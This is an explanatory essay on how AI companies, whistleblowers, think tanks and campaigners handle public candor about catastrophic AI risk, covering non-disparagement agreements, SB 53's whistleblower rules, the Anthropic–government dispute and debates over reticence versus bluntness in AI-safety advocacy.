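Google said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the year before the Reuters report. The three softened papers that reporters found would be about 1.5% of those. The true share could be much higher, because reporters don't hear from authors who quietly accept edits. But the cases that do reach reporters are probably not typical, like the best-known disputes over IPCC summaries.

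Published cases also leave out the papers that researchers decided not to write. Suppose a company's researchers have 100 ideas for papers about the harms of its products. They drop 40 because they expect trouble from reviewers, and write the other 60. Reviewers then soften three. Someone who compared drafts with published papers would find interference in 5% of them, although the review had affected 43 of the 100 ideas. Google's policy could easily have had this effect because it required consultation before the research began.

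### Non-disparagement agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that the agreement lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation.

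Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He added that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw a 10% chance of losing it for criticizing OpenAI would face an expected loss of $200,000. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could also have mistaken a former employee's silence for satisfaction with the company.

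Within about a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" their vested equity. It removed the clause from its exit papers and released past employees from it, unless the non-disparagement promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kwon apologized for the distress. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

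Whistleblowers separately asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up their complaint in a letter to Altman, worrying that the non-disclosure agreements might stop employees from making protected disclosures to regulators. These complaints concerned the right to report to the government, which is narrower than the right to warn the public.

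### The "right to warn" letter

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the broader right in June 2024. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed dangers ranging from inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. It pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers were not yet regulated.

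The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets, and not to punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed.

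Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. This difference fits the experiments in which people were more willing to warn when anonymous, though 13 signers are too few to show how most staff felt.

OpenAI responded that it agreed on the importance of rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, expressed skepticism, noting that the group had made few specific allegations and that Microsoft disputed the one Kokotajlo gave, about inadequate testing of a model in its Bing search engine. The lack of specifics could mean that confidentiality agreements constrained the group, or that its members had no shocking secrets to reveal.

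### Whistleblower protections in force

SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, adopted part of what the letter's signers wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Newsom Signs Groundbreaking AI Legislation into Law* (2025). Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may not punish employees who manage the risk of serious AI incidents for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

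The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The table shows how SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law together apply to some likely cases.

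| Speaker and disclosure | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|
| Any employee tells a government agency that the company has broken SB 53 | Yes |
| An employee who manages incident risk tells the attorney general about a specific catastrophic danger | Yes |
| An employee in unrelated work reports the same danger, with no violation of law | Not under SB 53 |
| An independent contractor reports it | No |
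| Any employee tells a newspaper that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone | No |

All the protected disclosures in the table go to the authorities or to people inside the company, so SB 53 does little to protect an employee who wants to warn the public. Even to these recipients, reporting a general belief that AI may cause extinction might not be protected, since the danger has to be specific.

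Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let the relevant employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. In court, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

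The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the law's coverage of dangers that aren't yet illegal, but points out that the fine for retaliation is only $10,000. Large developers face up to $1 million for other violations. Employees can also sue for damages, so the fine isn't the only deterrent. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) objects that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

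SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. As written, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. Any employee can report a breach to the state, but the law does not require a company to publish its staff's estimates of the risk.

Congress has still not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. It was considering proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen them. Existing securities law protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. It would cover Anthropic employees who reported that they thought the company had misled investors about risk, but not those who reported only that they thought its models were dangerous.

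Sayidali and colleagues also describe a case that shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if the firing was retaliation, SB 53 might not have protected her, because harm to children from a chatbot may not fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

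### Anthropic and the US government

Governments can also pressure a whole company. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

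In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan's article on the company's prospectus.

The dispute was over how a customer could use Anthropic's models rather than what the company had said about AI's dangers. A company that had never mentioned extinction could have refused the same terms and met the same response. The free speech ruling matters beyond this dispute because officials who can use procurement to punish one kind of public statement could use it to punish others, including warnings about AI risk. The appeals panel's decision leaves companies less sure that they are protected from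 such punishment.

Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the government could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. It said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections. A company facing these risks has a commercial reason to avoid another public argument with the government on any subject.

The clearest clash over speech about risk came after Evan Hubinger's public warning in September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop safeguards. Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). His remark was criticism rather than a penalty. Amodei's essay appeared seven months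 after the federal ban, so that earlier punishment had evidently not silenced him, though it may have made other executives more cautious.

### Warnings as marketing or lobbying

Some critics believe AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar accusation the next month, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. He said people were using dubious studies to scare the public so that regulation would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta had released many such models, so LeCun's employer also had an interest in how they were regulated.

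In reply to Sacks's accusation, Amodei said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had no reason to harm them. He also noted that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with revenue under $500 million. The exemption is partial because some of the law's duties apply to any developer that trains a model with enough computing power. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which would be odd if it were meant to protect them from small competitors. Those companies might still prefer it to a stricter law.

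The critics can point to at least one alarm that proved premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce deceptive text at scale. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the model that November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had presented the delay as a precaution and an experiment, not a prediction of disaster, but the episode brought it a great deal of attention for a model that now seems very weak.

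Marketing doesn't easily explain warnings that cost the speaker money or embarrass the employer. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticize OpenAI. In November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, that some researchers there thought the companies should pause training new models and that staff accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. An advertising campaign would be unlikely to include that accusation. Other experts thought people could keep control of much more capable systems, so the interviews don't show that the companies' staff agree on the danger.

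On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitments to unilaterally pause development. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

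People can sign that statement for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks AI is safe may conclude from Anthropic's behavior that the company is exaggerating the danger and doesn't believe its own warnings. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may conclude that Anthropic does believe its warnings and is recklessly building the technology anyway.

Anthropic's leaders have offered a reason for warning about AI while building it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in February that Anthropic would help nobody by ceasing to train models while competitors raced ahead. Suppose its executives believe that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival leads and 15% if Anthropic does. They could then honestly warn of a terrible risk and still try to win the race. But each company has a motive to consider itself the careful one, and if several do, their competition could raise the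 risk to 25%.

After the share sale, Amodei said that rapid development and safety did not necessarily conflict. He promised that Anthropic would not yield to pressure from business or politicians, and that it would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control. Outsiders could hold the company to the second promise more easily if it said beforehand what evidence would make it confident enough.

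## How think tanks and campaign groups manage credibility

Think tanks and campaign groups have little to offer except arguments, so they lose their influence if officials stop believing them, whereas a company can keep selling AI models even if people distrust what it says about their dangers. Some groups therefore soften what they say about extinction, while others think the softening makes them harder to believe.

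In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, Andrew Rich (2004) defines think tanks as independent nonprofits that rely on expertise and ideas to win support and influence policy. Think tanks don't have millions of members to remind legislators of, as the AARP does when it represents older Americans, so they depend on officials finding their research credible and independent of any financial interest.

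The number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by the end of the century, and well over half of the new ones had a recognizable ideology. They also marketed their work hard. In the first four months of 2002, while Congress was considering changes to welfare law, the Washington Post mentioned four think tanks 12 times in connection with them and four leading universities only twice, though Rich calls this a crude measure.

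Rich concluded from 135 interviews and a survey of congressional staff and journalists that think tanks' known ideologies and aggressive pursuit of attention had undermined officials' trust in experts generally. If the same is true of AI, one group's exaggeration could damage the credibility of groups that never exaggerated, so they would all have a reason to police one another's language.

### Four audiences

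According to the website On Think Tanks, the sociologist Thomas Medvetz sees think tanks as balancing academic credentials, political power, media presence and money. One think tank president told him that the job was like being a vaudeville performer who juggles and sings on stage, then runs into the audience to start the applause.

A think tank researcher can tell each audience something different about AI risk without telling any of them how likely a catastrophe is, and the statements could all be true. Suppose the researcher believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. The researcher tells academic reviewers, who want evidence, that few studies have measured the risk. The researcher tells a senator's aide, who needs material for a bill next month, that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. A reporter wants a short quote, so the researcher says "AI could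 kill us all." The researcher sends a donor interested in China a report on whether China will overtake the United States.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many think tank experts dropped earlier topics and proposed "terrorism studies", according to Medvetz in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*. Reporters often have to present both sides of an issue, so a think tank with a stated ideology can be as useful to them as a neutral one, according to *Think Tanks in America*, Columbia Journalism Review's review of Medvetz's book. This rewards groups for being predictable. Politicians often want support for what they already think, and the 2006 abstract of *Ideas versus Expertise* describes think tanks as having organized themselves to meet policymakers' demand for "supportive rather than original material".

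Medvetz said in an interview that independent thinking is "the exception rather than the rule" at think tanks (Bruckner, *The Think Tank Scholar*). His evidence is about what experts study and how they present it, but he did not compare their published statements with their private beliefs. He also wrote his book before AI became a major political issue.

The pressures also differ between organizations. In *Uncovering the veil of policy expertise*, Bechara, Bottom and Jang argue that audiences first sort think tanks into types, such as contract researchers and advocates. An official who expects alarm from a campaign group might be surprised to hear it from a government contractor, and either take it more seriously or suspect a problem at the contractor.

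### The charge of lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They had met many people who privately wanted to stop progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) but thought a halt politically impossible. In public, these people advocated milder policies and didn't mention that they wanted a halt, so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour wrote that hiding your beliefs in a way that will predictably mislead others is lying, whatever your intent.

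Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards, or to pause, as their models reach specified levels of danger. Many safety researchers endorsed these policies more loudly than they called for a halt. As a result, people told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority and that most of the community thought companies could safely continue. On this account, each researcher who stays quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak.

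Leahy and Alfour accepted that honesty could reduce a speaker's influence at first, but argued that concealment does more harm than people expect because it misleads potential allies and teaches junior staff to conceal their views too. They wanted major funders and safety organizations to call for a halt together, followed by staff at the AI companies and then by the companies' leaders. If many people spoke at once, each would suffer less for it, as in Kuran's model of revolutions.

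The most popular forum reply to the essay objected to the word "lying". The commenter conceded that hiding a belief could be misleading, but said most people would not call it a lie. The commenter also argued that it is not dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20.

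That example suggests a workable test for reticence. A researcher could say, "I would rather stop, but until that is possible I support these safeguards." Stating the preference for stopping takes a few seconds and prevents the misunderstanding that Leahy and Alfour complained of. A researcher who omits it, knowing that officials will mistake the safeguards for the ideal policy, is being reticent even if every sentence is true.

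Another commenter asked whether most staff at the organizations believed that AI progress should stop, and worried that the essay would treat genuine disagreement as secret dishonesty. Someone can believe the danger is serious without supporting a halt. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if companies continue unregulated, 5% under strict regulation and 8% under a halt that some countries ignore. That researcher could sincerely advocate regulation, and would misrepresent their own view by calling for a halt.

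A commenter who works in animal advocacy argued that social movements rarely make progress without compromise. But that commenter and another also discussed a role for people like Leahy and Alfour, since movements sometimes benefit from a "radical flank", a group whose demands make everyone else's seem moderate. If that happens with AI, blunt and cautious groups may need each other, provided that neither misstates what it believes.

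Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who had worked on scaling policies, as "the loudest silence". A commenter answered that Christiano had written publicly on the subject the same day. According to Axios, when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it before finding better ways to align it.

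### Measured words from company leaders

Defenders of the AI companies replied that the companies' leaders had made campaigners' work easier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction. If they had dismissed the idea as science fiction, campaigners would have lost one of their best arguments, which is that the people building the technology are worried about it.

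Leahy and Alfour's supporters instead compare what these leaders said with what they could have said. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay described a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world".

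One commenter called Altman's failure to mention extinction a lie of omission. Senator Blumenthal had helped steer the conversation toward jobs, but Altman had a second chance to mention extinction and instead used a phrase vague enough to describe a recession. Altman's earlier remark had given Blumenthal something to quote, but the public learned less from Altman's testimony than from that quotation.

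### Omitting, downplaying and concealing

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, discussed the essay with a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. The former employee had once agreed with Leahy and Alfour but had become more sympathetic to people who work with government. Explaining how AI might take over takes a long time, and many steps separate that argument from any particular bill. In a short meeting, the former employee was tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to terrorists misusing AI, which was also a sincere concern.

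The evidence that officials dislike talk of extinction was thin. The former employee had heard secondhand that one congressional office took a visitor less seriously after the visitor raised existential risk. Other staffers had said the subject would be poorly received, but gave no specific examples. The table gives the former employee's opinion of several common practices.

| Practice | Opinion |
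|---|---|
| Leaving out existential risk when it would take too long to explain | Probably fine |
| Saying there is "some chance" of a catastrophe one thinks overwhelmingly likely | Bad |
| Not volunteering one's ties to a controversial movement | Depends |
| Playing down those ties | Bad |
| Telling everyone to avoid the media in case they discredit the cause | Bad |

The movement was effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has provided much of the money and staff for AI safety. The former employee's provisional rule was to answer honestly when asked about these ties and never to ask other people to play them down. Some acquaintances had asked the former employee to understate their friendship, so answering a question truthfully would have felt like betraying them.

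Habryka objected strongly to concealed connections, but had little objection to short explanations. He had heard from several people in Washington that colleagues recruited like-minded people into policy jobs and then asked them to keep quiet about how well they knew one another. He thought the public had good reason to want this information after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, then a prominent effective altruist, had committed an enormous fraud. He also feared that if officials discovered a hidden network, they would distrust everyone who might belong to it.

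Affiliations affect how much weight a statement deserves. If five advisers from different organizations recommend the same licensing law, a senator may count five independent opinions. If all five have the same donor and learned the argument from the same friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence, even if each of them is sincere. The senator can't account for this without knowing about the connections.

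Rich found that many think tanks, including ideological ones, try to show that they are independent of narrow groups of supporters. In remarks to the New York Times, reproduced by UC San Diego, Medvetz said that "everyone in Washington has their own expert" and compared this to other ways of turning money into political influence. In AI safety, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that many leading figures share donors and speak at effective altruist conferences. The researcher Richard Ngo said that outsiders struggle to judge how far to trust the movement's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as seeking power.

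Naming donors is among the easier forms of openness, because an organization can do it without settling any internal argument about the probability of extinction. Disclosure can still harm the organization. The former Conjecture employee thought some of the stigma attached to effective altruism was unfair, including the idea that it serves billionaires' selfish interests. Habryka replied that believing one's critics are mistaken is not enough to justify concealment. He would accept concealment from dissidents under a dictatorship, who could expect persecution if they told the truth.

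Campaigners for candor can also be tactical. Habryka said in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would make diplomacy with the company harder. The former employee had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If Habryka's version is right, the incident weakens Conjecture's standing to accuse others but doesn't refute its argument.

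### Jason Matheny's "I do not know"

Habryka's example of evasiveness was Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. As Habryka recalled, a senator who had mentioned apocalyptic risks asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny "just responded with 'I don't know'".

According to the official U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, Senator Gary Peters ended a hearing on March 8, 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, with a question for all three witnesses. He said commentators had warned about artificial general intelligence, often in "apocalyptic, scary stories", and asked what risks it posed, how likely "that" was in the near future, and how fast the technology was moving. "That" could have meant either artificial general intelligence itself or the apocalyptic outcomes in the stories.

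Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a civil liberties group, left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues and said she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said AGI did not keep him up at night, because its harms would be the same as today's. Matheny said, "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question." He added that governments could already require outside testing and track where large amounts of computing power were going, whether AGI was nearer or farther away than people thought.

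Matheny went straight on to timing, so he probably meant that he did not know when AGI would arrive, which could well have been true. But he never answered the first part of the question, about what risks AGI would pose, and a senator could have left without knowing whether he worried about losing control of AI.

Matheny did warn of other dangers in his opening statement, which described "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared", including AI-designed biological weapons. Six weeks later, he told another Senate panel that new cyber and biological weapons without reliable defenses kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Both warnings were about people misusing AI. He had also thought about AI that goes wrong by itself, since he had pushed for more attention to "badly designed artificial intelligence" as head of an intelligence research agency,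 according to Wired's *A National Security Insider Does the Math on the Dangers of AI*.

The transcript shows an incomplete answer, but it can't show that Matheny concealed a belief. Showing that would require his own estimate from March 2023, and Habryka was relying on an impression of what Matheny thought.

RAND later discussed the subject much more directly. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators in March 2025 what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. By then RAND could hardly have seemed eccentric for asking, because the leading companies were openly trying to build such systems.

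### Soares's case for courage

In 2025 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for bluntness in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners notice when speakers are ashamed of what they believe, so an official will treat the danger of extinction as an embarrassing opinion if the speaker does. Officials are more likely to take the danger seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious concern that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share.

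Soares recalled a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, and that the process could start in as little as three years. The guests had held back to protect their credibility with an official who was already more alarmed than they sounded.

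Soares uses "courage" to describe what a person says rather than how they say it, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. His advice also applies to people without extreme beliefs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can say without apology that 5% is far too high and that governments should do more to reduce it.

He also cited the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Other people to whom they had distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also mostly endorsed the book.

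Soares openly acknowledged that few of the celebrities he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The two had tried to record every approach in a table, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Five endorsements out of seven is impressive, but the sample is small, and Soares was relying on memory when he described his success with distant connections.

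People can also praise a book without agreeing with it. A former general might want people to discuss extinction while thinking it very unlikely. When Soares wrote his essay, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. Public commitments are more convincing, and a campaign in Britain has since persuaded more than 100 politicians to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

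### The lesson of SB 1047

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The friend had helped draft the bill, and Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The drafters chose a milder approach, the legislature weakened the bill further, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

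Soares's essay argues that the bill was so mild that politicians suspected its supporters of having another motive. He described it as more or less requiring annual safety reports, and argued that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for so little. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians saw an ordinary dispute about an ordinary industry.

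His evidence is weak on this point. Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote in California, and both could have opposed a bill about extinction for the same reasons. The bill was also stronger than he suggested, since the final version required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut down their models. Newsom's stated objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

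Critics of Soares's advice ask which opponents of the bill would have supported a stronger version. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill presumably would not have. Later events also give some support to the friend's view. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which asks less of developers and requires neither a shutdown capability nor outside audits. But public attitudes may have changed during that year, and a law can pass because it is too weak to make much difference.

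The choice between a mild bill and a strong one depends on how much each would reduce risk as well as how likely each is to pass. Nobody knows these numbers for SB 1047, but suppose, as an illustration, that a mild bill has a 40% chance of passing and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, while a strong bill has a 10% chance and would reduce it by five. The expected reductions are 0.4 and 0.5 points, so the strong bill is slightly better even though it will probably fail. If its chance of passing falls to 5%, the mild bill is better.

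A blunt bill that fails might still start a debate that makes a later law possible. But people who work in Washington worry about "poisoning the well," meaning that congressional staff who dismiss a clumsy proposal may also dismiss a careful version six months later.

Soares admitted that he and his friend had each read the failure of SB 1047 as support for what they already believed. The same thing happened when Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Soares's friends thought Cruz was being dismissive, while Soares was pleased that the senator had raised the subject at all.

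### Starting with jobs and children

Some campaigners prefer to start with harms that people already fear. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues proposed that campaigns lead with jobs, relationships and mental health. Extinction ranked last of six themes in their message test. They argue that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their experience. They also note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent researchers signed public warnings in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

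People can worry about something without looking it up, so low search numbers don't prove that they are indifferent. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. The searches are better evidence of what prompts people to look for a political response.

John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about existential risk, defended a similar strategy in comments to Transformer in 2026. His main concern is extinction, but he said "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, said that protests about jobs, surveillance and data centers would draw crowds that a message about extinction could not.

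This strategy is candid if the campaigners sincerely care about jobs and say openly that they also fear extinction, but reticent if they hide that fear from the people they recruit. Parents who joined a campaign to protect children from chatbots might feel used if they learned that its leaders mainly wanted to stop superintelligence.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a broad coalition might forget about extinction altogether. Demands that rally a crowd, such as a ban on new data centers, may also be bad policy. Leicht thinks the AI safety movement's greatest strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

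Other advisers tell experts to protect that credibility by avoiding unrelated politics. A researcher who posts about immigration or taxes may lose half the audience for a warning about AI, and opponents can also use the posts against colleagues. Critics answer that the public already distrusts supposedly neutral experts and will guess their politics anyway. Avoiding unrelated politics doesn't conceal anything about AI unless the researcher also avoids questions about AI because they have become partisan.

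Organizations also reject language that could encourage violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center could reject the remark without softening its own warnings, because how dangerous AI is and which responses are acceptable are separate questions.

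### Bolder speakers or better AI

Politicians discuss extinction far more openly than they did in 2023, and campaigners who favor bluntness take some of the credit. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka suggested that AI policy specialists had spent about five years urging others to avoid the media, and that governments began to act only after people ignored this advice and signed open letters in 2023. But he also offered another possible explanation, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted governments to act and that people would have laughed at anyone who had spoken up earlier. Soares's friend made a similar point about SB 1047, saying that courage may have worked in 2025 without being the right approach in 2023.

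The events of September 2026 support the rival explanation, at least in part. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", his post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar odds of disaster for years. AI itself had changed most in the previous year, becoming much better at working independently, attacking computer systems and speeding up AI research. Even then, many people took the supporting statement by Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger as a public relations blunder or a marketing ploy.

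Campaigners could tell the two explanations apart by varying their message while AI itself stays the same. A group with meetings at 100 congressional offices could choose 50 at random, open those meetings with the risk of extinction and open the rest with misuse by terrorists. It would then count how many offices agreed to a second meeting, recording every refusal, even a polite one. If 30 of the first 50 offices agreed and only 20 of the others did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone.

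## Keeping personal and institutional voices apart

An organization that can't agree on blunter language about a danger, or doesn't want it, can keep its official wording and let its members say more in their own names. In *When it's right to be reticent*, the science writer Philip Ball (2007) advised climate scientists to stay cautious when speaking for science but to feel free, as individuals, to voice intuitions that go beyond the evidence. He thought James Hansen's colleagues were right to hold back in 1989, even though Hansen's claim about global warming has held up, because there was not yet enough evidence and Hansen "could just as easily have been wrong".

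Ball's division works only if listeners can tell whether they are hearing a person or an institution. The table compares six ways of handling the two voices.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What the audience learns | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-voice policy | Staff who disagree | The organization's position, but not how many staff share it | Leaders can change the position without asking the experts who must defend it |
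| Scholars speak only for themselves | The organization, which can't campaign as a bloc | What each author thinks | The organization can take credit for good work and disown bad work |
| Official text beside personal writing | The speaker, who must keep two roles apart | The agreed view and one member's own | The speaker can borrow the institution's authority for a private opinion |
| Recorded dissent | The dissenter, who becomes known for the objection | Who objects to which sentence | One objector can make near-agreement look like an even split |
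| Joint statement | The signers, though each has company | The least that all the signers accept | Organizers can publicize the signatures and not the refusals |
| Resignation | The person who leaves | That one insider cared enough to go | Someone who leaves for other reasons can claim a principle |

Bengio uses his personal writing to give policy advice that the safety report leaves out. Recorded dissent in an official text is rarer, and the report's interim edition printed only one objection. Few readers may notice a dissenting footnote, but those who do learn exactly which passage is in dispute, whereas a vague compromise would have hidden the disagreement.

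### One voice or many

A one-voice policy forbids staff to publicly contradict the organization's position. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has a well-known one. Its *Why We Speak with One Voice* explains that staff debate policy internally, including at monthly all-staff meetings, and then promote a single solution. Its researchers, lobbyists and press officers can all argue for the same position at the same time, and its half a million members know what their money supports.

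The rule is hard on experts who lose the internal debate or never hear about it. In May 2022 Luke Coffey, who directed the Heritage Foundation's foreign policy center, posted "Let's not blow it" about a $40 billion aid bill for Ukraine. In The Dispatch's *Partisanship Over Policy at the Heritage Foundation*, he said senior managers ordered him to delete the post within a day. Heritage Action, the foundation's lobbying arm, had publicly opposed the bill without consulting him. He left about a month later, saying he could not stay and be truthful. Alexis Mrachek, a Russia analyst who resigned that July, said Heritage Action had contradicted the existing one-voice position and so created a new one that she was not allowed to contradict.

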